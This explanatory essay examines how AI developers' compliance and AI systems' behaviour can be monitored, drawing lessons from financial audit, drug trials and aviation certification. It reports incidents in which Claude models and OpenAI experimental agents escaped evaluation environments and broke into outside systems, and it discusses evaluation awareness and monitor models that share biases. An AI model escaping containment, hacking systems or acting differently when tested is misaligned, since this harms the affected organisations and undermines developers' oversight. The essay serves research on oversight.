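# Monitoring AI Systems for Compliance: Why It Is Hard, and What Finance, Pharmaceuticals and Aviation Offer

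## What compliance monitoring is, and which rules AI developers must now follow

Compliance monitoring means gathering and judging evidence on whether someone is following a rule. Bank examiners do it by reading loan files, drug inspectors by walking through factories, and aviation authorities by reviewing airlines' maintenance records. The practice is new in artificial intelligence. Before August 2025, neither the European Union nor any American state had binding safety duties in force for the companies that build the largest general-purpose models, so those companies were free to keep or drop their promises about testing and security.

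The newer rules apply to developers, the companies that build AI models and are responsible for them, and mostly to developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems receive less rigorous third-party scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains. Such scrutiny is difficult because an outsider who knows less than the company, and sees only part of its work, has to find out whether the company is following the rules. Finance, pharmaceuticals and aviation faced the same difficulty long ago.

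### The chain from rule to consequence

Monitoring has five steps. It starts with a rule, such as a ban on releasing a model that gives serious help to someone making a biological weapon. Somebody then has to turn the rule into a requirement that an outsider can check, such as passing a named set of tests before release. The tests produce evidence, which a judge compares with the requirement. The judge may be an auditor, an official or a company's own board. If the judge finds a breach, a consequence follows, such as a fine, a recall or a delayed release.

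The weakest link limits how many breaches lead to a consequence. Suppose the requirement covers 90 per cent of the breaches its drafters had in mind, the evidence reveals 90 per cent of those, the judge recognises 90 per cent of what the evidence reveals, and a consequence follows in 90 per cent of the recognised cases. Then about 66 breaches in 100 lead to a consequence (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). If the evidence reveals only 10 per cent, the figure drops to about 7 in 100, and perfecting every other link would raise it only to 10.

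Bernard Madoff's investment fraud is a real case of this kind. American law plainly forbade him to invent trades, and the penalties were severe. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets, received six substantial complaints about his business between 1992 and 2008, and its staff examined or investigated him several times. They worked largely from papers Madoff gave them, and the SEC's inspector general found in 2009 that they had never checked his reported trades with an independent third party.

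Brundage and colleagues write that public information about frontier AI rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation (a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do). It also doesn't usually reveal whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

### The developer's conduct and the system's behaviour

Compliance monitoring covers both the developer's conduct and the AI system's behaviour. Conduct includes whether the company ran the tests it promised, guarded the model against theft and reported its accidents, while behaviour means whether the system kept to its rules as it worked. Monitoring behaviour has become more pressing as developers sell agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own with access to email, code and the web. If a customer forbids an agent to open certain records, finding out whether it obeyed means checking the agent's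 actions, because the developer's compliance file will not show them.

A developer can follow rules about its own conduct while its models still misbehave. Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. The models had reached the internet from evaluation environments, the enclosed settings in which developers run tests. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models got beyond the test environment. Because conduct rules require developers to run tests, an inspector who checked only that the evaluations had been completed could have passed all three companies.

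An AI system's behaviour has no close parallel in a drug or an airframe. Chemists can test a sample from a batch of tablets, and as long as the factory keeps its process steady, the result holds for the rest of the batch. A wing bends under a given load on the test rig as it will in flight. Drugs can have rare side effects and wings can suffer unexpected metal fatigue, but neither behaves differently because it is being tested. An AI system takes instructions in ordinary language and meets situations that nobody listed in advance. It may also be able to tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, and this may change how it behaves.

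Bank traders are a closer comparison, because they work under written rules with a good deal of freedom and have chances to hide a breach. Banks therefore limit the positions traders can take, record their calls and messages, and have a separate office confirm each trade. Many also make traders take two consecutive weeks of leave, so that a colleague has to manage their positions. Even so, Jérôme Kerviel's unauthorised positions cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in January 2008. He had previously worked in the part of the bank that processes and checks trades, and he used his knowledge of the controls to get round them with fictitious offsetting deals.

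Monitoring an AI system is harder than monitoring a trader in some ways and easier in others. A trader can lose a licence or go to prison, but an AI system can't, so deterrence has to act on the developer or the business that uses the system. A single model may also run in many thousands of copies, each with the same flaw. But a developer can log everything an agent does, replay the same situation a hundred times with small changes, and study the model's internal workings, which a bank cannot do with its staff.

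In GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues write that third-party evaluators have so far mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. They want outside evaluators to examine at least how a company monitors the agents it runs in-house, what permissions and security controls it places on those agents, and how well aligned its models are, meaning how reliably they pursue what their developers intend. The first two concern the company's conduct, and the third concerns the models' behaviour. Brundage and colleagues make a similar point with the term "abstraction error", which means drawing a conclusion about a whole organisation's risk from testing one component in isolation.

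### Who judges, and how sure the judge can be

In a self-assessment, a company checks its own compliance. This is quick and well informed, and every industry relies on it for most day-to-day monitoring. But the employee who finds a problem answers to the managers it would embarrass, and Brundage and colleagues point to self-assessment's "checkered track record in many industries".

In a third-party audit, an outside auditor examines non-public evidence and publishes or delivers a conclusion that others can rely on. In a public inspection, an official does the examining. The inspector may know less about the technology than an auditor but has legal power to enter premises, demand records and report breaches, whereas an auditor usually sees only what a contract allows. Any such examination can lead to certification, a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, person or organisation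 meets a named standard. In many trades, a company may not sell without certification.

Judges also differ in how much confidence they offer. The benchmark is the reasonable assurance given by a financial audit, which is high but not absolute confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement (roughly, an error big enough to affect an investor's decision). The auditor tests samples of transactions, confirms balances with banks and customers, and checks more thoroughly where the risk of error or fraud is greater. A review is cheaper and gives only limited assurance, with the accountant reporting that they found nothing to suggest the accounts were wrong.

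Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor still depends heavily on information the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word, and it covers risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, the highest level. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Financial auditors, by contrast, already have to plan for the possibility that management is lying, and they have long-established procedures for doing so.

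### Who checks what in finance, pharmaceuticals and aviation

In finance, a company listed on an American exchange prepares its own accounts, and its managers must assess its internal controls over financial reporting. An independent accounting firm audits the accounts and, at larger companies, the controls as well. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, inspects the accounting firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the board and pursues offenders. Banks also have compliance officers and internal auditors who check the business units, and government examiners who review the bank's loans, capital and management. At the largest banks, the examiners work year-round.

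A drug company runs its own clinical trials under a plan it files with the regulator in advance. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives the detailed data as well as the company's summary. Its statisticians can redo the analysis before the agency decides whether to approve the drug, and its inspectors visit trial sites to compare the submitted data with patients' records. Manufacturing is covered by a separate code, good manufacturing practice. A quality unit in the factory, independent of production, approves or rejects each batch, and FDA inspectors examine the plant and the unit's records. After approval, the company must pass reports of side effects to the FDA.

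Aviation regulators check the design, the factory, the individual aircraft and the operator separately. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate once a manufacturer has shown that a design meets the safety rules, a production certificate for the factory, and an airworthiness certificate for every aircraft. Manufacturers' own employees do much of this certifying on the FAA's behalf, an arrangement called delegation. Airlines need a certificate too, and FAA inspectors review their maintenance and training. A different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. It cannot fine anyone, and it may criticise the FAA as freely as the airline.

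In finance, pharmaceuticals and aviation, companies do most of the compliance checking themselves, knowing that an official with the right to enter their premises may come to inspect.

### The rules at the end of 2026

Four sets of rules matter most to frontier developers in Europe and the United States: the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, notes that SB 53 has inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

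| Rule | Who must act, and from when | What they must do | Evidence | Who looks at it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that put such models on the EU market; duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Document the model and adopt a copyright policy; for the most powerful models, also test, reduce risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | Technical file; public summary of training data; evaluation records | The European Commission's AI Office; business customers see part of the file |
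| EU Code of Practice | Developers that choose to sign; published July 2025 | For the most powerful models, write a safety framework, follow it, and in most cases bring in outside evaluators | The framework; a report on each model | The AI Office |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers and users of AI in fields such as hiring and credit, from 2 December 2027; AI inside regulated products, from 2 August 2028 | Manage risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight, assess conformity before sale | Technical file, logs, declaration of conformity | Often the maker alone before sale, for some systems an accredited body; national authorities afterwards |
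| California SB 53 | Developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue; since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents; protect whistleblowers | Framework, model reports, summaries of risk assessments | The public; the Office of Emergency Services; the Attorney General |
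| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers; from 1 January 2027 | Much as in California, plus a disclosure statement to the state | Framework, incident reports, disclosure statement | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General |
| White House Accord | Six signatory companies; first dates 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Set up internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Reports by the internal teams and the auditor | The board committee |

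A strict compliance regime would combine binding rules, specified evidence, regular outside checks and penalties for breach. The EU comes closest. Under its AI Act, the heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a status presumed for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The AI Office can demand documents from the developers of these models and can obtain access to the models to test them, but most of what it receives is still the developers' own account of their work. Signing the Code of Practice is optional. Signatories can use it to show compliance with the Act, while other developers must show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

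The high-risk rules cover AI that helps decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan. Most of them should have applied from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, therefore moves the dates to those in the table. The Union had rules and authorities to enforce them, but lacked requirements that those authorities could check.

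California took a lighter course with SB 53. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes its main elements as published frameworks and transparency reports, risk assessments shared with the state, incident reports and whistleblower protection. SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire an outside auditor every year, as SB 1047, a stricter bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have done. The incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis of the bill. That office also receives summaries of the risks that large developers find when using their own models internally.

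*California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The company therefore drafts the detailed requirements, and the state can penalise it for departing from them. This gives the company an incentive to be vague, because a vague framework leaves the Attorney General very little to enforce. In the law's findings, the California Legislature describes its aim as more transparency and adds that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

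Ziosi defends SB 53's approach on the grounds that regulating too early may lock in bad policy, while waiting too long may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies a role in verifying the claims. The disclosures are meant to inform better laws later. Brundage and colleagues, however, argue that transparency alone cannot support well-founded trust, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. The disagreement is limited, since Ziosi also holds that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. The law does not currently require any outsider to examine the confidential evidence before a model goes on sale.

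New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law after amendments in 2026. It differs most in who oversees frontier developers. New York gives that role to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and has long experience examining companies, but not AI models.

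The White House Accord is not a law and creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" in its title means AI. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. However, the signatories said it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

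The accord sets out four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to make sure that the models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways. An internal team confirms that these controls work, and an independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses the same thing. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and sees that problems are fixed. The accord therefore covers both the system's behaviour and the developer's conduct. The design closely resembles a listed company's financial controls, which also combine internal controls, internal audit, an outside auditor and an audit committee, but it has no equivalent of the PCAOB or the SEC.

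The dates came later, from a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies made a softer commitment on the board committee, which they "will aim" to have meet by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Desai (2026), whose firm sells such assessments, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors.

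OpenAI's first step under the accord gives an idea of how much the wording leaves open to interpretation. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four independent assessors, including the research groups METR and Apollo Research, and presented this as honoring the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible, but also finds that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's 12 September pledge to bring in outside evaluators with the same access as employees.

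## Turning a rule into a requirement that can be checked

The disagreement over whether OpenAI's four contracts honour the White House accord is partly about wording. An auditor can settle such a disagreement only if somebody has turned the rule into a statement that specific evidence can show to be true or false. Accountants, drug regulators and aircraft engineers have each found a way to do this.

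### How finance, medicine and aviation do it

Accounting standards specify how companies must record each kind of item. For example, under American rules, most companies may not value unsold stock above the price they expect to get for it, less the cost of selling it. Auditors then break each figure in the accounts into assertions, the separate claims that managers make when they publish it. A line reading "stock, $10 million" implies that the goods exist, that the list is complete, that the company owns the goods and that they are worth that much. Auditors test existence by picking items from the ledger and looking for them in the warehouse. They test completeness by picking items off the shelves and looking for them in the ledger. If a company has invented stock, auditors should discover this when they test existence, but they can miss it if they only test completeness.

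Drug trials have to guard against researchers who choose their measure of success after seeing the results. Suppose a drug does nothing, and its maker measures 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one does so is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Companies therefore name a primary endpoint, the outcome that will decide whether the trial succeeded, before the data come in. Since 2007, American law has also required them to enter most drug trials in a public register.

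Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, when the American register opened, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. Kaplan and Irvin thought that declaring outcomes in advance may have contributed, though a before-and-after comparison cannot prove it. Registration also achieves little if nobody compares the registered plan with the published results. Goldacre and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, made that comparison for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found 354 registered outcomes missing from the articles and 357 new ones added without comment.

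Aircraft software has the most literal method. DO-178C, a standard that the FAA accepts as a way to show that airborne software meets its rules, requires traceability, which means written links from each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that exercise it, and back again. The take-off warning horn is a simple example. The rule in the first row below is real, and the figures in the other rows are invented.

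| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule (US airworthiness rules, section 25.703) | A warning must sound early in the take-off roll if the wing flaps are outside the approved take-off range |
| System requirement | Sound the horn when the aircraft is on the ground, the thrust levers are forward and the flaps are outside 5 to 15 degrees |
| Software requirement | Switch the warning signal on within half a second of all three conditions becoming true |
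| Code | A statement that joins the three conditions with "and" |
| Tests | Runs with the flaps at 4, 5, 15 and 16 degrees, and runs with each condition false in turn |

For software whose failure could be catastrophic, DO-178C requires tests showing that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Testing four of the eight possible combinations is enough here. The horn must sound when all three conditions are true and stay silent in the three tests where only one is false. A reviewer can also start from the code and trace each line back to a requirement. The manufacturer has to remove or explain any line that doesn't trace to one.

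Software that can be traced to its requirements can still be unsafe if those requirements are bad. The flight-control software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, behaved broadly as its requirements specified, but they allowed it to push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading.

### Where the method breaks down for AI

Vague wording in a law matters less than whether anyone can measure what the law requires. American aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance defines as about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers estimate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. AI rules use similar words but don't attach a number to them. Under the EU's Code of Practice, for example, developers judge whether a model's systemic risk is "acceptable" by criteria that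 they largely define themselves. Nobody has failure rates for the parts of a language model, and testing alone can reveal little about very rare failures.

A deeper difficulty is that a learned model has no line of code that implements a rule. An ordinary program refuses a forbidden request because a programmer wrote an instruction to refuse it. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusted until the model's answers were close to what its developer wanted. Researchers can find some internal patterns connected with refusal, but they cannot identify the weights that carry out a rule against helping with weapons and show that nothing else interferes with them.

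Some rules for AI systems are still traceable, because ordinary software surrounds the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model that writes and runs code, describes one rule that is traceable and one that is not. In the cloud version, the agent works inside an isolated container with network access off by default. An inspector could find that setting, read it and test it. The second rule is that the model should not destroy changes a user has made to the files. OpenAI trained the model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. An inspector could check this rule only by running the model many times and counting the failures.

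Aviation faces the same problem when it uses machine learning. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance that replaces part of the link to code with requirements on the training data, the learning process and the range of conditions in which the system may operate. The guidance covers applications that assist a human or work together with one, whose uses are much narrower than those of a general-purpose agent.

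### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety promises, alleged that the release broke the law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so the allegation depended on the wording of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

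The framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A table lists each capability beside the harm that might follow and the safeguards required. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (a model working against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But the harm column describes a model that gets past OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

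GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. OpenAI also wrote in its report on the model that it reviewed the model's in-house activity only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. If the misalignment requirement applied, OpenAI came close to admitting that it had not met it.

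OpenAI argued that the requirement did not apply. In a note in the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the "intended meaning" was that the safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*) that the model had not shown such autonomy on proxy evaluations, and that internal experts had confirmed this. But OpenAI conceded that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

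The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not prove that the new one lacked this ability. The group added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and found no ambiguity. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's side, reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same view.

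The text favours the Midas Project's reading. The column that lists the safeguards is unconditional, and long before the dispute an outside blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers this kind of safeguard. OpenAI's reading still has some support, because a safeguard is presumably meant to prevent the harm described beside it. A second table in the framework could support either reading. Its row on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model reaches High in any area, which could mean every such model or only those that are also autonomous.

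Even under its own interpretation of the rule, OpenAI treated uncertainty inconsistently. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but it withheld the misalignment safeguards because nobody had demonstrated autonomy. OpenAI also reported signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the cyber tests, and said that government testers had seen the model keep making progress through tens of hours of analysis.

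The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December 2026 it had announced no finding on GPT-5.3-Codex. A later allegation concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was published in May and written to meet legal requirements. It covers "loss of control", including an inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework commits OpenAI to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories. The Midas Project found no tiers in the reports for the next three releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident it complied, and pointed to its evaluations under the older framework, which has no loss-of-control category. This allegation is easier to check, because anyone can see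 whether a report contains a tier, though not whether OpenAI assigned one privately.

California sued OpenAI in November over a July attack in which the company's experimental agents reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The statutes named at the head of the complaint cover unfair competition and nuisance, and SB 53 is not among them. OpenAI had asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It is also preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models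 Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### How ambiguous the rules for models are

Developers also publish rules for the models themselves, in plain-language documents called model specifications or constitutions. These cover matters such as when to refuse a request or how to treat a controversial question. *SpecEval* (2025) tested how well 16 models from six developers follow these rules. An AI model wrote prompts to test more than 100 statements from published specifications, and other models judged whether each answer complied. The study's minimum standard was that a developer's model should satisfy that developer's rules when its own model is the judge. Compliance differed by up to 20 per cent across developers. This figure reflects differences in interpretation as well as broken rules, since a judge may read a rule differently from the people who wrote it.

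Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in the rules themselves in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two legitimate values, such as serving a business customer and being fair to the public, and gave them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' answers diverged significantly in over 70,000 cases. Strong divergence was a good predictor of problems in the specification, either because two principles contradicted each other or because the text did not settle the case. An apparent breach in such a case is weak evidence of non-compliance, because another reader of the same rule might judge the answer compliant.

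Courts have long had to apply unclear texts consistently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) adapts two legal methods for doing this to AI. The researchers had a panel of AI models apply written principles to 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations with chatbots. In one test, they rewrote the rules that the panel disagreed about, much as a legislature amends a statute. In the other, they kept the rules and gave the panel instructions for interpreting them, like the canons that guide judges. Both methods made the verdicts significantly more consistent. A panel can agree and still be wrong, particularly if its models are similar and were trained in similar ways. But the method lets drafters find a rule's unclear cases with little effort before anyone has to obey it. In 2025, for example, OpenAI could have asked a panel of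 readers how to treat a model with High cyber capability and uncertain autonomy, when little depended on the answer.

### Whether it is too early to audit

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of verifying and auditing developers' claims about the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. She writes that these claims are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. A good score on an alignment benchmark, for example, may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such benchmarks. Cotra works with the evaluation group METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

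She wants outside investigators to start by producing evidence as scientists do, forming hypotheses about a risk and finding ways to test them. They should publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that rival companies can copy what works and outside scientists can judge both the risk and the investigators. Shared technical standards would come later, followed by uniform enforcement.

Her argument is strongest for claims about how a model will behave. Claims about a developer's conduct are often specific enough to check already. For example, an auditor with access to a company's records could find out whether it ran a promised test before release. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do this kind of work now, comparing a company's practice with its stated policies, the law and the industry's best practice. They also want auditors to set their own measures and criteria rather than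 only validate the company's. That would help with vague claims, but different auditors might then hold companies to different standards.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, had already offered a different approach to the problem. They accept that fixed standards for AI models go out of date quickly. Within a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model, the ability to read images and a built-in image generator, and a standard written for the first version would have missed most of what mattered in the last. They would therefore audit the development process as well as the finished model, as regulators do with medicines and nuclear power. One of their suggestions resembles registering the endpoints of a trial. Before training, a developer would record what it expects the model to be able to do, and auditors would compare the prediction with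 the result. If the model did much more or much less than predicted, that would show that the developer doesn't understand it well.

Process audits are less informative in AI than in drug manufacturing. A factory inspector can rely on the approved process because clinical trials have shown that the drug it produces works. No one has comparable evidence that a particular way of training an AI model produces a safe one, so an auditor could confirm every step and still know little about whether the model is safe. Cotra seems right here to put gathering evidence before setting standards.

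Manheim and colleagues also propose a standing AI Audit Standards Board, independent of the companies, that would keep revising how auditors examine AI systems. Gallagher makes a similar comparison to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private nonprofit that writes American accounting standards under the SEC's oversight. Such a board could not supply missing science, but it could start by specifying the form of the evidence, for example by requiring developers to state the exact conditions of each test and what result would count as failure. This would give Cotra's investigators more information to use.

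### Precise rules or broad principles

Accountants have argued for decades about how precise a standard should be. American rules once kept a lease off the balance sheet if, among other things, the payments were worth less than 90 per cent of the asset's value, so companies designed leases that fell just below that threshold. SEC staff estimated in 2005 that listed companies had about $1.25 trillion of lease commitments off their balance sheets. American standard-setters have since changed the rules to put most leases on the balance sheet. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, asked experienced financial executives to classify a lease. Those who worked from a less precise standard were less likely to choose the treatment that made the company's finances look better.

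AI already has a similar case. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent and said the threshold did not apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent. With a precise threshold, the company could aim just below it, but outsiders could also see the first breach at once. Google, by contrast, promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". When an updated version of its Deep Think system scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, up from 31.1 for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, Google first replied that the older model's evaluations applied.

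Precise rules with serious consequences also put pressure on the people who do the measuring. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy of pausing at set capability thresholds, said the policy created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause. To meet its legal duties under SB 53, it had already published a separate framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with that framework.

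The policy analyst Dean Ball, like Ziosi, defends SB 53 for leaving the details open while the technology is changing quickly. That is a sound reason to keep technical thresholds out of statutes, but not a reason to let each company set its own. In aviation, the rule uses the term "extremely improbable", and guidance defines it with a number that the FAA can revise without changing the rule.

Someone with authority also needs to interpret broad principles before a product goes on sale. A drug company can ask the FDA to agree in advance that a planned trial's design and endpoints are adequate, and the agency aims to answer within 45 days. OpenAI had no such authority to ask whether its misalignment safeguards applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, so it published its own answer in a note on the day of the release.

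## What testing before release can and cannot prove

Developers usually support a claim of compliance with tests they ran before release. A failed test shows that the product broke the rule at least once, but a clean result is harder to interpret because a product that fails only rarely will also pass most short tests. Statisticians can calculate how much a clean result proves, which is little when failures are rare.

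### The rule of three

Suppose an AI system breaks a rule in a fraction p of its uses. A tester runs n independent trials under the same conditions as real use and sees no breach. Each trial had a probability of 1 − p of being clean, so the chance of a completely clean run was (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the tester rules out any value of p that would have made this chance less than 5 per cent. The largest value left is the one for which

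(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. One breach in the n trials would raise the limit to about 4.7/n.

Showing that a system breaks a rule less than once in a million uses takes about 3 million trials without a breach. At a billion uses a day, there could still be up to 1,000 breaches daily. That volume is realistic, since OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT alone received about 2.5 billion prompts a day.

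| Trials without the failure in question | Highest failure rate they leave open |
|---|---|
| 1,500 patients in drug trials | 1 in 500 patients |
| 2,600 hours of test flights, roughly what Airbus flew before the A350-900 was certified | 1 in about 870 flight hours |
| 4,000 samples from a language model | 1 in about 1,300 samples |
| 3 million uses of an AI system | 1 in a million uses |
| 3 billion flight hours | 1 in a billion flight hours |

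Someone also has to judge each trial. Three million transcripts are too many for people to read, so developers use another AI model as the judge. If that judge wrongly flags one clean answer in 1,000, people have to check about 3,000 false alarms. If it misses half of the real breaches, the tester needs twice as many trials to support the same claim.

### The billion-hour problem in aviation

Testing cannot practically verify aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without such a failure to demonstrate that rate, or about 340,000 years of continuous running. Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) by calculating the expected wait for a first failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion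 chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, the wait was 1.14 million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000 units running side by side.

They also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take hundreds of thousands of years to appear.

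The second shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each and found far more joint failures than there would be if failures were independent. For very reliable software, testing cannot establish whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli give an example in which two versions would probably run for 100 years without failing together, even though their joint failure rate was 1,000 times what it would be if they failed independently.

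The same warning applies to AI safeguards. A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add a filter, and have a second model monitor the first. Three layers that each miss one breach in 1,000 will together miss one in a billion only if their mistakes are unrelated, and the layers are often similar models trained by the same company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model graded bad transcripts more leniently when told that a Claude model had written them. The difference was only 0.1 points out of 10, but multiplying the layers' miss rates is unsafe when they share a bias of this kind.

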